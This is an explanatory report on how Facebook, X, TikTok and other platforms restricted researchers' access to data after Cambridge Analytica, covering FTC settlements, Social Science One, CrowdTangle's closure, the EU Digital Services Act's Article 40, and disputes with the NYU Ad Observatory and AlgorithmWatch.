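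Twitter also tightened its rules, although Kogan's project had not involved it. Bruns reports in *After the ‘APIcalypse’* (2019) that Twitter began requiring developers in July 2018 to describe in detail how they would use its data. Twitter also declined to renew the contract of Texifter, a company that sold Twitter data to academics, and Texifter closed its service that September. Most of Twitter's public API stayed open, so researchers lost much less access there than at Facebook.

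### Netvizz and myPersonality

Many researchers could not write their own programs to query an API, so they relied on tools others had built. Bernhard Rieder of the University of Amsterdam ran Netvizz, which had exported Facebook data into ordinary files since 2010. Early versions covered friendship networks, groups and pages, according to *Studying Facebook via data extraction* (2013).

Rieder, Abdulla and colleagues (2015), in *Data critique and analytical opportunities for very large Facebook Pages*, used Netvizz to study "We are all Khaled Said", a page that helped start the Egyptian revolution of 2011. Nearly 1.9 million users had been active on it. Anyone could read the posts without an account, but no team could have copied that much activity by hand.

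Netvizz had to pass Facebook's new review to keep its access to public pages. On August 11, 2018, Rieder told colleagues that he had failed to get it approved. According to Bruns, Facebook did not make its reasons clear. Weltevrede recounts in *Apps and Their Affordances for Data Investigations* that parts of the tool kept working for a while before it lost public page content, ending nine years of use. Rieder predicted in The Conversation's *Facebook risks starting a war on knowledge* that Facebook would push academic research into arrangements that gave the company more control.

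Other researchers had similar trouble. In January 2019 a researcher at the Université libre de Bruxelles asked the Association of Internet Researchers mailing list (AoIR, 2019) whether anyone had passed Facebook's review. He suspected that the company was hostile to academic research.

Facebook had stronger grounds for acting against myPersonality, whose data SCL had wanted. Stillwell launched it in 2007 as a personality test on Facebook, and by 2012 millions of people had taken it. Many also agreed to donate their profile data for research. Stillwell and a colleague, Michal Kosinski, gave the records, with names removed, to more than 280 people at nearly 150 institutions. Facebook suspended the app on April 7, 2018. In May, *New Scientist* reported that a working username and password for the data had been on a public website for about four years. Facebook banned the app in August, saying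 that its operators had refused an audit and shared data with too little protection.

The two cases had little in common besides their timing. The myPersonality records were sensitive, and poor security had put them at risk. Netvizz exported mostly public material in its last years, and Facebook did not publicly accuse Rieder of leaking anything.

### What one researcher could collect

The table compares what a researcher with an ordinary app and willing participants could get from Facebook and Instagram through their APIs.

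| Data | Early 2014 | 2016 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants' own profiles | Most of what they agreed to share | The same, but Facebook had to approve anything beyond the basics | Less, with stricter approval and no politics, religion, education or work history |
| Participants' friends | Profiles and likes, if the friends' settings allowed | Only friends who also used the app | The same, after Facebook's approval |
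| Public pages | Posts and comments | Posts and comments | Posts and comments, but only after Facebook's approval |
| Groups | Posts, comments and members, with permission for closed groups | Much the same | Posts and comments, usually without names, if Facebook and an administrator approved |
| Events | Guest lists and posts, with a participant's permission | The same | Neither |
| Instagram | Public posts | Public posts, for approved apps | Older API closed to this use |

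By 2016 a researcher could no longer do what Kogan had done, because an app no longer received data about users' friends who had not joined it. The later cuts to public page data did nothing to prevent a repeat of his method. The restrictions on groups and events were easier to justify on privacy grounds, because those APIs still exposed people who had not agreed to share anything with an app. The limits on participants' own profiles were also easier to justify, if one believes that people click through consent screens without reading them.

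Some academics welcomed part of the change. *User-centric approaches for collecting Facebook data in the post-API age* cites the communication scholar Cornelius Puschmann, who thought the restrictions could end a "wild west" in social media research. The myPersonality case supports his view. But Facebook could have required researchers to protect data better and still let them collect public posts.

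In 2018, a group of researchers made a related complaint in *Facebook shuts the gate after the horse has bolted*, published in Internet Policy Review. One of them, Anja Bechmann, had asked colleagues to list published work that relied on API data and received a large collection within hours. The group feared that such work could not continue. Bruns also suspected that platforms had used the scandal to frustrate critical research.

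Businesses fared better than academics, according to *The Disinformation Landscape and the Lockdown of Social Platforms* (Walker, Mercea and Bastos, 2019). For example, Facebook still offered its Public Feed API to a limited set of media publishers. Walker, Mercea and Bastos also doubted that scraping could replace the lost APIs, because it takes more labour and yields smaller samples, and web pages may not display details that an API would supply, such as exact times or identification numbers.

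### Penalties and lawsuits

On July 24, 2019, the FTC announced that Facebook would pay $5 billion, about 9% of its previous year's revenue, to settle charges that it had violated a 2012 FTC order by misleading users about their control over their data. One of the FTC's complaints was about the one-year grace period for existing apps, during which it said "surreptitious data collection" continued. The settlement also required Facebook to supervise outside apps more closely and cut off developers who would not certify that they followed its rules. The same day, Facebook agreed to pay $100 million to settle a US Securities and Exchange Commission case accusing it of misleading investors about the misuse of data.

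Kogan and Nix settled with the FTC without paying a fine. They had to delete the data and anything they had made from it, according to the Benton Institute's *FTC Grants Final Approval to Settlement with Former Cambridge Analytica CEO*. Cambridge Analytica, which had filed for bankruptcy in May 2018, did not defend itself, and in December 2019 the FTC found that the company had deceived consumers.

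Facebook users also sued, and in December 2022 Meta agreed to pay $725 million to settle a class action over its sharing of users' and friends' data with outside companies, including Cambridge Analytica. Meta admitted no wrongdoing. The settlement covered Americans who had used Facebook at any time from May 2007 to December 2022. A federal judge approved it in October 2023, an appeals court upheld it in early 2025, and payments of about $30 each began later that year.

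In November 2024 the US Supreme Court dismissed Facebook's appeal in a shareholder lawsuit, allowing it to go ahead. Mark Zuckerberg and other current and former directors settled a separate shareholder case in Delaware in July 2025, on the second day of trial. The settlement terms, made public that November, provided $190 million for the company.

### How the costs affected later decisions

Companies learned from these payments that a leak through an outside developer could cost billions, but no regulator had fined Facebook for turning away a researcher. Nathaniel Persily and Joshua Tucker, who had both worked on data-sharing projects with Facebook, argued in Brookings' *How to fix social media?* that the scandal had created "a presumption against open researcher access" at Facebook and other platforms.

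Persily and Tucker's account comes from people who dealt with Facebook directly, but it cannot distinguish the company's fear of fines from its reluctance to face scrutiny. Facebook's use of its FTC settlement shows why the two are hard to tell apart. In August 2021, it cut off New York University researchers who were studying political advertising, citing its obligations under the FTC order. AlgorithmWatch, a German research group, reported that the FTC called this claim "inaccurate" and encouraged Facebook to make exceptions for good-faith research. *Facebook shuts down research, blames user privacy rules* (Ingram, 2021) quotes Laura Edelson, one of the researchers, calling privacy "a pretext".

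The order gave Facebook a reason to check who received personal data but did not require the company to refuse every researcher. Facebook still shared some data after 2018, though much more cautiously. For Social Science One, it withheld records about individuals, released only totals for each web link, and added random noise to protect users.

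## What replaced the open data feeds, and how well has it worked?

On April 9, 2018, five days after restricting its APIs, Facebook announced that it would share data with academics through a new programme, soon named Social Science One. It followed this with two larger efforts, a joint study of the 2020 US election and a searchable library of public posts. Facebook, which renamed itself Meta in 2021, decided what data each effort would include and how long the effort would last. EU law now also gives researchers a right to some platform data, but the first people to request internal data under it have waited a long time.

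### Social Science One

Gary King, a political scientist at Harvard, and Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, designed Social Science One and explained it in *A New Model for Industry–Academic Partnerships*. They wanted to solve a problem of trust. Companies did not want to share data with academics who might reveal trade secrets or embarrass them, and academics did not want to do research that a company could veto.

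King and Persily proposed giving academics two separate roles. A commission of senior scholars would sign confidentiality agreements, find out what data Facebook had and choose what to release. In return, its members would give up the right to publish research using that data. Other academics would then propose studies, and independent reviewers would pick the best. The winners would get data and a grant, and could publish without Facebook's approval. The money came from foundations with differing politics, including the Charles Koch Foundation and the Omidyar Network. If Facebook broke its promises, the commission was supposed to say so publicly.

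King and Persily expected the first data release to take about two months, but it took twenty. In April 2019 the programme announced its first researchers, about 60 people at 30 institutions, before Facebook had the promised data ready. In August the foundations gave Facebook until the end of September to deliver the data or lose their support. The programme's European advisers complained publicly in December that academics still had nothing close to adequate access.

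Facebook released the main dataset in February 2020. It covered about 38 million web links, each shared publicly roughly 100 times or more. For each link, the dataset gave the number of people who had seen, clicked or shared it, broken down by country, age group and gender.

Much of the delay came from Facebook's decision to protect users with differential privacy, a mathematical method that limits what anyone can learn about one person from published statistics. Facebook added a random number to each count before releasing it. If the dataset lists 12 clicks for a link, nobody can tell whether a particular person's click is among them, because the true number could easily be 11.

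The random numbers average zero. They barely affect large counts but can be larger than the small ones. Suppose they have a standard deviation of 40, which puts about two-thirds of them between −40 and 40. A link with 20,000 clicks would then usually appear to have between 19,960 and 20,040, an error of at most 0.2%. A link that only 10 women over 65 had clicked might appear to have 50 clicks from that group, or −30.

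Researchers can reduce the problem by adding up many links, because the errors partly cancel out. If 400 links each have 10 clicks from older women, the true total is 4,000 and the typical error is:

40 × √400 = 800

The typical error is 20% of the total, but it falls to 4% with 10,000 such links. A researcher could therefore estimate how often older women clicked on false news in general, but not how often they clicked on one obscure story.

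The noise also makes relationships look weaker than they are. If a researcher uses the noisy counts to predict something else, such as votes for a party, and the noise varies as much as the true counts do, an ordinary regression will find a relationship only half as strong as the real one. King and the political scientist Georgina Evans published a way to correct this bias, but the corrected estimates are still less precise than the original data would have allowed.

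In 2021 researchers learned of an error that no such correction could fix. Fabio Giglietto, a researcher at the University of Urbino, compared the dataset with a report on popular content that Facebook had published that August and found that the numbers did not match. Facebook then admitted that it had left out US users whose political leaning it could not detect, who made up about half of its American users, according to The New York Times. Facebook apologised and blamed a technical error.

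Facebook's data left out American users who showed no political leaning. These users probably click on different links from people who do show one, so studies of American users may have reached wrong conclusions. Nothing suggests that Facebook left them out on purpose. But researchers had used the data for a year and a half before Giglietto found the mistake, which was possible only because Facebook had released other figures to compare the data with.

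### The 2020 election study

Talia Stroud of the University of Texas at Austin and Joshua Tucker of New York University led the 17 outside academics who worked with Facebook on its 2020 election study. Both had served on Social Science One committees.

The academics had the final say over the analysis plans and the wording of the papers. They registered the plans in advance, which made it hard for anyone to drop an unwelcome result quietly. Facebook paid for the research but did not pay the academics, and it could object to a paper only on privacy or legal grounds. Facebook's staff controlled the data, ran the experiments and did the analyses on internal systems. The academics could not look through the raw records of individual users.

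The experiments had safeguards that the emotional-contagion study lacked. Participants agreed to take part, and an ethics board at NORC, the research organisation that ran the surveys, reviewed the project.

The first four papers appeared in July 2023. In one experiment, Andrew Guess and colleagues replaced some users' algorithmic feeds with chronological ones for three months. Other experiments removed reshared posts or showed people fewer posts from like-minded sources. None of these changes measurably affected how polarised the participants were. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, said the papers added to research finding little evidence that key features of its platforms alone cause harmful polarisation. But a three-month experiment on some users cannot show how social media has affected a whole society over many years.

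Michael Wagner, a professor at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, observed the project as its independent rapporteur. He judged the studies rigorous and trustworthy but did not think they should be a model for future collaborations. The academics could request analyses only of data they knew about, and Meta's staff knew far more about what the company had. Meta's staff also had a lot of influence over which work came first. Wagner called the arrangement "independence by permission", meaning that the academics were independent because Meta let them be.

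A later dispute showed why a company's control of its platform matters even when academics control the papers. Guess and colleagues had found that people with chronological feeds saw more content from untrustworthy sources than those with the usual algorithmic feed. In 2024 Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues pointed out in *Science* that the algorithmic feed was not the usual one for much of the experiment, because Facebook had made temporary emergency changes around election day to limit false claims of voter fraud. They estimated that misinformation's share of what users saw fell by at least 24%.

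Suppose that 5% of posts in a chronological feed come from untrustworthy sources, compared with 4% in the normal algorithmic feed. If emergency changes cut the algorithmic feed's share by 24%, to about 3%, an experiment run during that period would find a gap of about two percentage points instead of the normal one. Readers might conclude that Facebook's algorithm protects people from misinformation much better than it usually does.

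Guess and colleagues replied that they had studied the platform as it was during the election, and that their paper had warned that the results might differ at another time. This is a fair defence of the experiment, but it does not show how the normal algorithm compares with a chronological feed. *Research opportunities and challenges of the EU’s Digital Services Act* treats the episode as an example of how undisclosed algorithm changes can bias research done through a platform. Facebook had partly disclosed the changes, saying publicly in November 2020 that it was temporarily demoting some election content, but outsiders could not tell how much this had altered the feeds in the experiment.

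### From CrowdTangle to the Meta Content Library

CrowdTangle, a tool for tracking public posts, was closer to the APIs that researchers had lost. Facebook bought it in 2016, let journalists and fact-checkers use it, and began giving vetted academics access in October 2019. According to Vermeulen's *The Keys to the Kingdom*, it counted reactions, shares and comments on posts from public pages, public groups and public figures on Facebook and Instagram. It also compared each post with a benchmark, so users could spot posts that were doing unusually well. It did not show how many people had seen a post.

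Meta stopped accepting new CrowdTangle users in January 2022. In April 2024, the European Commission opened an investigation, partly because it feared that closing the tool would leave nobody outside Meta able to monitor election content in real time. Meta kept CrowdTangle running through the European elections in June, then closed it on August 14, less than three months before the US presidential election.

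Meta replaced CrowdTangle with the Meta Content Library, which has some data that CrowdTangle lacked. Researchers can see a post's view count, read its comments and search the public posts of many more personal accounts. View counts are especially useful because a post with few reactions may still have reached a large audience.

Fewer people can use the Meta Content Library than could use CrowdTangle. Applicants must work for an academic institution or a nonprofit that does scientific or public-interest research, so journalists at commercial newspapers, who had used CrowdTangle heavily, do not qualify. A data archive at the University of Michigan reviews the applications, so Meta does not pick the researchers itself. Successful applicants must do much of their analysis in a secure online environment, and Meta limits what they can download.

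The library also lacks CrowdTangle's real-time tracking, according to *The Future of Platform Research Depends on Collective Action* (Samuel, 2025). This is a serious loss for fact-checkers trying to catch rumours on election day, though it matters little to historians studying past elections.

Neither tool would help answer some of the most important questions. In August 2026 Meta agreed, subject to court approval, to limit American teenagers' time on its apps and their use late at night. Boutopoulou asks who will be able to check independently whether such measures work. Public posts don't show when teenagers use the apps or what they see there, so researchers would need data that only the company has.

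### A legal right to data in the European Union

European officials first tried to get this access by agreement. In 2018 they planned a code of practice that would commit platforms to giving academics data for research on disinformation. According to Vermeulen, companies ended up with a weaker commitment, to share data and work with academics "if relevant and possible". Companies that did not want to go further could cite the GDPR, the EU's privacy law, which carries heavy fines. In 2020 Vermeulen therefore called for a legal duty to share data with researchers.

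Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act imposes that duty on platforms and search engines with more than 45 million users in the EU. There were about 25 such services as of September 2026, according to *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026). Researchers can use the data only to study "systemic risks" in the EU, a broad category that includes illegal content, threats to elections, and harm to children or public health. A company that breaks the law can be fined up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover, according to *Digital Services Act* (Peers, 2026).

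Researchers apply differently for public and non-public data:

| | Public data | Non-public data |
|---|---|---|
| Examples | Posts and the number of likes or shares they have | What users saw in their feeds, records of moderation, internal documents |
| Who can apply | Non-commercial researchers, including those at nonprofits | Researchers at universities and other research organisations |
| Who decides | The platform | A national regulator |
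| What the platform can do | Reject applicants who it thinks do not qualify | Ask the regulator to change a request |

The regulator that makes the final decision on non-public data is the one in the country where the platform has its European base. For most large platforms this is Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán. A request goes through these steps:

1. The researcher applies through an online portal, either to the regulator at home or directly to the one in the platform's country. If the researcher applies at home, that regulator gives an initial assessment and passes the application on.
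2. The regulator in the platform's country checks seven conditions, which Coimisiún na Meán's *Vetted Researcher Data Access* sets out. Applicants must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and be able to keep the data secure. The data must be necessary and proportionate for the project, which must help people understand systemic risks or measures against them. Applicants must also commit to publishing the results free of charge.
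3. If the regulator approves, it sends the platform a "reasoned request", a formal demand for the data.
4. The platform has 15 days to ask for changes. It can do so only if it does not have the data, or if sharing it would seriously endanger security or confidential information such as trade secrets. It must also suggest an alternative.

The researcher therefore does not have to persuade the company that a project is worth doing. Klinger, Ohme and Seiling's *Open Sesame?* describes this as a major improvement and points out that the nuclear, pharmaceutical, tobacco and fossil fuel industries never had to give independent researchers comparable access. It also notes that people outside the EU can apply if their project concerns risks there.

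Researchers could not use the right to non-public data until the Commission wrote detailed rules, known as a delegated act. The Commission adopted them in July 2025, and they took effect on October 29, according to Agence Europe's *DSA* (2025). The rules set up the portal, set deadlines for regulators and specified what a reasoned request must contain. They also let regulators consult independent experts and provided for mediation when a platform objects to a request.

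Outside researchers don't know what data a platform has, so they can't easily describe what they want. To address this, the delegated act also requires platforms to publish catalogues of their data. According to the text on EUR-Lex, these catalogues need not be complete, and researchers can ask for data that isn't listed. But Klinger and colleagues found that only a few platforms had published useful catalogues.

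The law firm Hogan Lovells describes a related disagreement over how specific requests must be. Companies fear "fishing expeditions", meaning requests for large amounts of data without a clear purpose. Researchers reply that they cannot describe in advance the evidence for a risk nobody has discovered yet. The law also leaves "data" undefined. Annabell (2026) argues in *Regulating a floating signifier* that platforms take advantage of this by interpreting the word as anonymised totals in ready-made datasets. This would exclude much of what researchers in the humanities and qualitative social sciences need.

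### How platforms have handled requests for public data

Platforms design their own application forms for public data. *In Critical Condition* (Scott and Seiling, 2025) reports that X's form had 11 required fields, while Meta's had 53 questions, including the applicant's date of birth. A short form is not always better, because it may lead researchers to leave out information, and the platform may later reject them for the omission. TikTok accepted only applicants from Britain, the United States and the European Economic Area, although the law has no such restriction.

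Some platforms also made researchers accept terms that would rule out ordinary research. Scott and Seiling report that YouTube prohibited them from drawing conclusions about its usage or revenue, TikTok restricted the disclosure of aggregated data, and X prohibited "monitoring" sensitive events. A study of how false claims spread during a riot could easily break X's rule.

Approval seems to have become easier, judging by the companies' own figures. Klinger and colleagues report that TikTok accepted 34% of applications in the second half of 2024 and 76% in the first half of 2025. YouTube's acceptance rate rose from 33% to 61%. The figures don't include the usual reasons for rejection, so it is unclear whether the companies became more lenient or applicants learned what to write in their applications.

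Researchers who reported their experiences to Klinger and colleagues' project waited an average of 69 days for a decision from X, 32 from TikTok and 13 from YouTube. These averages come from only 17, 13 and 3 applications, and people with a bad experience may have been more likely to report it. Scott and Seiling mention some waits of more than 200 days.

Even a two-month wait can ruin an election study. Samuel describes a European research organisation that asked X for data on how voters discussed parties during a German election. X demanded more documents than the law requires and then refused without a clear explanation.

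Approval does not guarantee good data either. Scott and Seiling report that researchers found gaps and errors when they compared what platforms gave them with data they had scraped independently. The platforms ban scraping even for research in the public interest, so researchers who obey the terms have no easy way to check the official data.

### The Commission's cases against X, Meta and TikTok

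In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, the first fine under the Digital Services Act. Only part of the case was about researchers. The Commission also objected to X's paid blue checkmarks, which it considered deceptive, and to problems with its public ad archive.

According to eucrim's *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision*, the Commission objected to X's application process for researchers and to its ban on scraping and other independent collection of public information. On this reading, a platform breaks Article 40 if it offers researchers an official tool but forbids them to collect public data themselves, so other platforms with similar bans would also have to change their terms.

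X and related parties filed three separate court cases against the decision on February 16, 2026, one of them on behalf of Elon Musk, X's owner, according to heise online's *Elon Musk's X takes action against EU million-euro fine for DSA violations*. Another applicant, X.AI Holdings, argues that the Commission invented duties that Article 40 does not contain. According to its summary of the case in the Official Journal of the European Union's *Case T-120/26* (2026), the article does not regulate the scope of access or how platforms provide it. If the court agrees, platforms will have much more freedom to decide what researchers get.

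X has also had to propose changes while the cases continue. In July 2026 the European Commission accepted X's plan to improve transparency and researchers' access to data. The Commission's *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026) calls the plan an important step. Whether it works will depend on what X gives researchers who apply under the new arrangements.

In October 2025, the Commission also preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had failed to give researchers adequate access to public data (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations*, 2025). It was worried that this could hinder research into whether users, including children, come across harmful content (DW, *TikTok, Meta in breach of transparency obligations*, 2025). Meta denied breaking the law. TikTok said that the Commission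 was asking it to relax safeguards that European privacy law requires, and called on regulators to explain how it could follow both laws.

On November 30, 2026, Meta settled other parts of its case by making binding promises to simplify how users report illegal content and challenge moderation decisions. The European Commission's *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content* does not mention researchers' access, which the Commission had criticised in the same preliminary findings a year earlier.

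The Commission has had less difficulty with AliExpress, a Chinese shopping site, which agreed to binding commitments that give researchers several ways to get data. Scott and Seiling consider these commitments a useful baseline for other companies. But an online shop probably has less to fear from research on elections or teenagers' mental health than a social platform does.

### The first requests for non-public data

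Legal scholar Catalina Goanta and computer scientist Anda Iamnitchi were on one of the first teams to request non-public data. The team wanted to study whether paid influencers and live streams on TikTok had unfairly helped candidates in Romania's 2024 presidential election. The Commission was already investigating TikTok over the election. The team asked for public posts that it could not get reliably through TikTok's API, and for non-public data such as how users reshared videos outside the app, which content they reported and how TikTok enforced its rules.

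The team applied on October 28, 2025, the day the portal opened. The Irish regulator rejected the application on February 19, 2026, more than a year after the election. *If at first you don't succeed* (Goanta and Iamnitchi, 2026) reports that the application failed five of the seven conditions. The regulator wanted stronger evidence that the applicants were qualified researchers, were independent and could protect the data. It also wanted a better justification for the data and time period, and a clearer account of what they would publish.

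Some of these failures had little to do with the quality of the research. The applicants worked full time at two Dutch universities, but they did not prove their status because the Irish regulator accepts documents only in English and Irish, and theirs were in another language. They had also assumed that Dutch law would govern their application because they had sent it to the Dutch regulator, but that regulator's assessment was not binding.

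Goanta and Iamnitchi mostly blamed themselves. They had prepared the application like a research grant proposal, and later concluded that it was closer to a legal case. A regulator that orders a company to hand over private data must be able to defend the order in court, so it needs better evidence than a funder does. They now advise applicants to involve their university's lawyers, data protection officer and security staff from the start. Many researchers can't easily reach such people, and small institutions may not employ them.

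Applicants must also show who is paying for their project, but before paying, funders often want to know that researchers can get the data. Klinger and colleagues call this a "Catch-22". It does the most harm to early-career researchers and poorer institutions, according to *Research opportunities and challenges of the EU’s Digital Services Act*. Researchers at large universities may therefore be the most likely to succeed, and they were also best placed to arrange private partnerships with companies before the law existed.

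Researchers disagree about whether to apply now or wait. Klinger and colleagues urge them to apply now, because regulators need strong requests to defend if platforms resist. Goanta and Iamnitchi warn that poorly prepared applications waste the time of regulators with few staff and delay other applicants. The two positions are compatible if early applicants are well prepared, but the first applicants had to apply before regulators had published much of their guidance.

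By May 19, 2026, regulators had received 49 applications, mostly for social media data, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). Almost seven months after the process opened, a Commission official said that no researcher had yet obtained any data, according to Brandstätter's *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (2026). The official thought the process was improving and that regulators were getting closer to granting access. The Irish law firm Matheson also expected Coimisiún na Meán to issue its first reasoned request soon.

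It is hard to judge from so few applications how platforms will respond, because regulators must approve requests first. So far, the regulators' checks have been the main obstacle. Platforms can object once they receive reasoned requests, and Klinger and colleagues expect that some may challenge the requests in court.

In August 2026 the Commission added Reddit, the game platform Roblox and ChatGPT to the list of services subject to the strictest rules. In a conference talk that Bruns describes, the social scientist Katrin Weller found it odd that ChatGPT counts as a search engine. The Commission put ChatGPT in that category because it can search the web and the law has no category for large AI services. Researchers could therefore use Article 40 to ask what ChatGPT shows people who search for election news. But lawmakers wrote the article for platforms and search engines, so it is unclear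 how much it would help researchers examine the model itself.

### What researchers say about their access

The Coalition for Independent Technology Research, which supports and campaigns for outside researchers, surveyed 91 of them on six continents for its 2025 annual report. Samuel reports that about 6 in 10 struggled to get the basic data they needed, 7 in 10 were concerned about their safety and nearly 9 in 10 called funding their biggest challenge.

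*The State of Independent Technology Research 2025* (2025), a survey report by the Coalition for Independent Technology Research, seems to have drawn its respondents largely from the Coalition's own members. It describes itself as "woven from the voices of Coalition members". The Coalition had more than 450 members in late 2025, so even if all 91 respondents were members, only about a fifth of the membership took part. People who have lost access or faced threats have more reason to join such a group and to answer its questions. The survey is therefore good evidence that many researchers have these problems, but it cannot show how common they are among everyone who studies platforms.

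The survey also does not compare the same researchers before and after platforms closed their APIs. Some respondents probably never had good access, especially outside Europe and North America. More of them worried about funding than about access to data, partly because the US government had cancelled many research grants in 2025. The two problems make each other worse when a platform charges for data, as X now does.

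## What happened to researchers who collected platform data without permission?

Some researchers scraped public posts or collected data through volunteers' browser extensions instead of waiting for companies to supply it. In 2021 Facebook closed the accounts of one such team and pressed another until it stopped collecting data. In 2023 X sued a nonprofit, blaming its research for tens of millions of dollars in lost advertising. US courts have mostly stopped treating a breach of a website's terms as a crime, but a company can still sue over the breach or close the researcher's account.

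### The NYU Ad Observatory

Advertisers on Facebook can show an ad only to certain people, such as married men. In 2021, Facebook's public library of political ads did not include these targeting choices. Laura Edelson and Damon McCoy, computer scientists at New York University, collected them through volunteers who installed a browser extension called Ad Observer.

Whenever a volunteer saw an ad on Facebook or YouTube, the extension sent the researchers the ad's text, image and link, the advertiser's name, the time, the browser's language, and the platform's explanation of why the volunteer was seeing the ad. Volunteers could add basic facts about themselves. The team said the extension did not collect their names, Facebook IDs, lists of friends or reactions to ads. The researchers combined the results with Facebook's own ad library on a public website, the Ad Observatory.

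About 16,000 people eventually took part. Their data showed that Facebook's archive was missing more than 100,000 political ads, as Edelson told Congress in *Testimony of Laura Edelson, NYU Cybersecurity for Democracy* (2021).

Facebook first objected to New York University (NYU) researchers' study of political ad targeting in the summer of 2020. On October 16, less than three weeks before the presidential election, it sent them a letter saying that they had broken its ban on bulk data collection, according to Fox Business' *Facebook seeks shutdown of NYU research into political ad targeting* (2020). It gave them 45 days to stop and told them to delete the data volunteers had donated. The researchers kept their browser extension running while the two sides negotiated. On August 3, 2021, Facebook closed their personal accounts.

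The Knight Institute (2021), a free-speech organisation at Columbia University that represented the researchers, said this happened hours after Edelson told Facebook that they were studying disinformation that appeared on the platform on January 6, the day of the attack on the US Capitol. The timing suggests a connection, although the dispute was already a year old.

Closing the accounts cut the researchers off from the ad library's API and from CrowdTangle, but it did not stop the extension, which ran in volunteers' browsers. The Ad Observatory went down, along with a private tool that civil society groups used to watch for hate and misinformation. Other academics who got their ad data from the NYU team lost access too.

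Edelson told The Markup's *Facebook vs. Independent Research* (2021) that a company worried about the extension would have sued, blocked it or asked the Chrome and Firefox stores to remove it. Facebook had shown in 2019 that it could block such a tool, when it stopped the news organisation ProPublica from collecting targeting data with an earlier version. The NYU team relaunched the Ad Observatory exactly a year after the closures, according to NYU Tandon's *New, enhanced AdObservatory.org provides transparency & insights on digital political spending* (2022).

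### Did the FTC order require Facebook to act?

In *Research Cannot Be the Justification for Compromising People’s Privacy* (2021), Mike Clark, a product management director at Facebook, wrote that Facebook had acted "in line with our privacy program under the FTC Order", which came with the company's 2019 settlement. Many readers took this to mean that Facebook had no choice.

The order restricted how Facebook shared users' data with outsiders, but Ad Observer's data came from volunteers. A Facebook spokesman soon conceded that the order had not forced the company to close the accounts. He said that the order required Facebook to run a privacy programme, and that this programme prohibited what the researchers were doing. Facebook had therefore not broken any promise to the government by tolerating the researchers, and it could have written an exception into its own rules.

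Two days after the closures, Samuel Levine, acting director of the FTC's Bureau of Consumer Protection, confirmed in a letter to Mark Zuckerberg that the order "does not bar Facebook from creating exceptions for good-faith research" (*Misleading Claims Regarding FTC Consent Decree*, 2021). He also complained that Facebook had publicly invoked the order without warning the FTC, a week after promising to keep the agency's staff informed. Facebook still had not restored the accounts when Edelson testified in late September.

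Clark also argued that the extension collected data about people who had never installed it. Edelson replied that these people were advertisers, whose names and pages are already public. Facebook suggested that the extension might also reveal which friends had liked or commented on an ad. Edelson said it read only what was inside the ad's frame. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, had reviewed the extension twice before recommending it. It reported in *Why Facebook’s claims about the Ad Observer are wrong* that the extension did not collect personal posts or information about friends. Mozilla had campaigned for more openness at Facebook, but anyone could check its findings because the extension's code was public.

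Facebook had also offered the team its own data on ad targeting, which Clark called more comprehensive. Three US senators questioned that claim in a letter to Zuckerberg released by the Office of Senator Warner (2021). They cited reports that the data covered only the three months before the 2020 election and left out ads that fewer than 100 people had seen. The second limit would hide some of the most narrowly targeted ads. Researchers also could not have used Facebook's records alone to find political ads that Facebook had failed to recognise as political.

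### AlgorithmWatch's Instagram project

AlgorithmWatch, the German research group, began a similar project in March 2020 to study how Instagram ranks posts. About 1,500 volunteers installed an extension that copied their feeds. AlgorithmWatch concluded that Instagram probably encouraged people to post pictures that showed their bodies in particular ways, and that politicians probably reached more people with pictures that had no text. Facebook denied both claims and called the research flawed, but did not specify any flaws.

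In May 2021 Facebook told AlgorithmWatch that the group was breaking the ban on automated collection, and that the company would move to "more formal engagement" if they could not resolve the matter. AlgorithmWatch took this as a threat to sue. On July 13 it ended the project and deleted its data, though its media partners kept anonymised copies. It said an organisation of its size could not risk a court case against a company worth a trillion dollars.

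Facebook denied that it had threatened to sue. It said in a statement printed in Engadget's *Researchers shut down Instagram study following backlash from Facebook* that it had wanted the group to comply with its terms and continue the research.

Facebook had a better privacy argument against AlgorithmWatch than against NYU. An Instagram feed contains pictures taken by or showing people who never agreed to join a study, and the extension sent some of this material to AlgorithmWatch. The group said its server deleted it on arrival, but Facebook said the system still violated the GDPR. AlgorithmWatch gave up before any court decided who was right.

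### Why companies distrust research tools

A browser extension can usually see much more than it needs. Chrome warned anyone installing Ad Observer that it could read and change their data on every Facebook page. Stratechery's *Facebook and the NYU Ad Observatory, Facebook’s FTC Decrees, Tradeoffs and Politics* argues that this access was the real problem, because volunteers' friends had not agreed to give the extension access to their information, regardless of what the researchers promised to ignore. An update can also make a harmless extension harmful, so reviewing the code once does not show that the extension will stay safe.

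Facebook had already dealt with Aleksandr Kogan, who, like the NYU team, worked at a respected university and asked people to install software for research. Techdirt (2020) called Facebook's threat to the NYU team a mistake but considered the company's nervousness understandable after Cambridge Analytica. When researchers first ask for access, a company may struggle to tell a careful one from one who will misuse the data, and it will be blamed if it trusts the wrong one.

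This is a good reason to inspect research tools, but a weaker reason to ban them. Kogan's app took friends' data from Facebook's servers through a channel Facebook had built, and outsiders could not see what happened to it. The NYU team published its code. Facebook could have asked anyone who wanted an exception to do the same, though reviewing every tool and update would have cost money. Even Mozilla conceded that deciding which outsiders to allow is not easy.

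Privacy was probably not Facebook's only concern. A contributor to Tech Policy Press' *Facebook, NYU, and the “risks” of public interest research* had heard Facebook employees make the privacy argument for years, but concluded that the company also considered how research might affect its reputation and finances. When The Markup asked why Facebook had gone after NYU and not similar projects, Edelson said that her team published data on how political advertisers targeted people. She added that Facebook had a "rational economic interest" in controlling information about its ad market.

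### When is breaking a website's terms a crime?

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) of 1986, the main US law against hacking, makes it a crime to obtain information from a computer without authorisation or by exceeding authorised access. A first offence can bring up to a year in prison, or up to five in more serious cases. A company can also sue under the Act, usually if it has lost at least $5,000.

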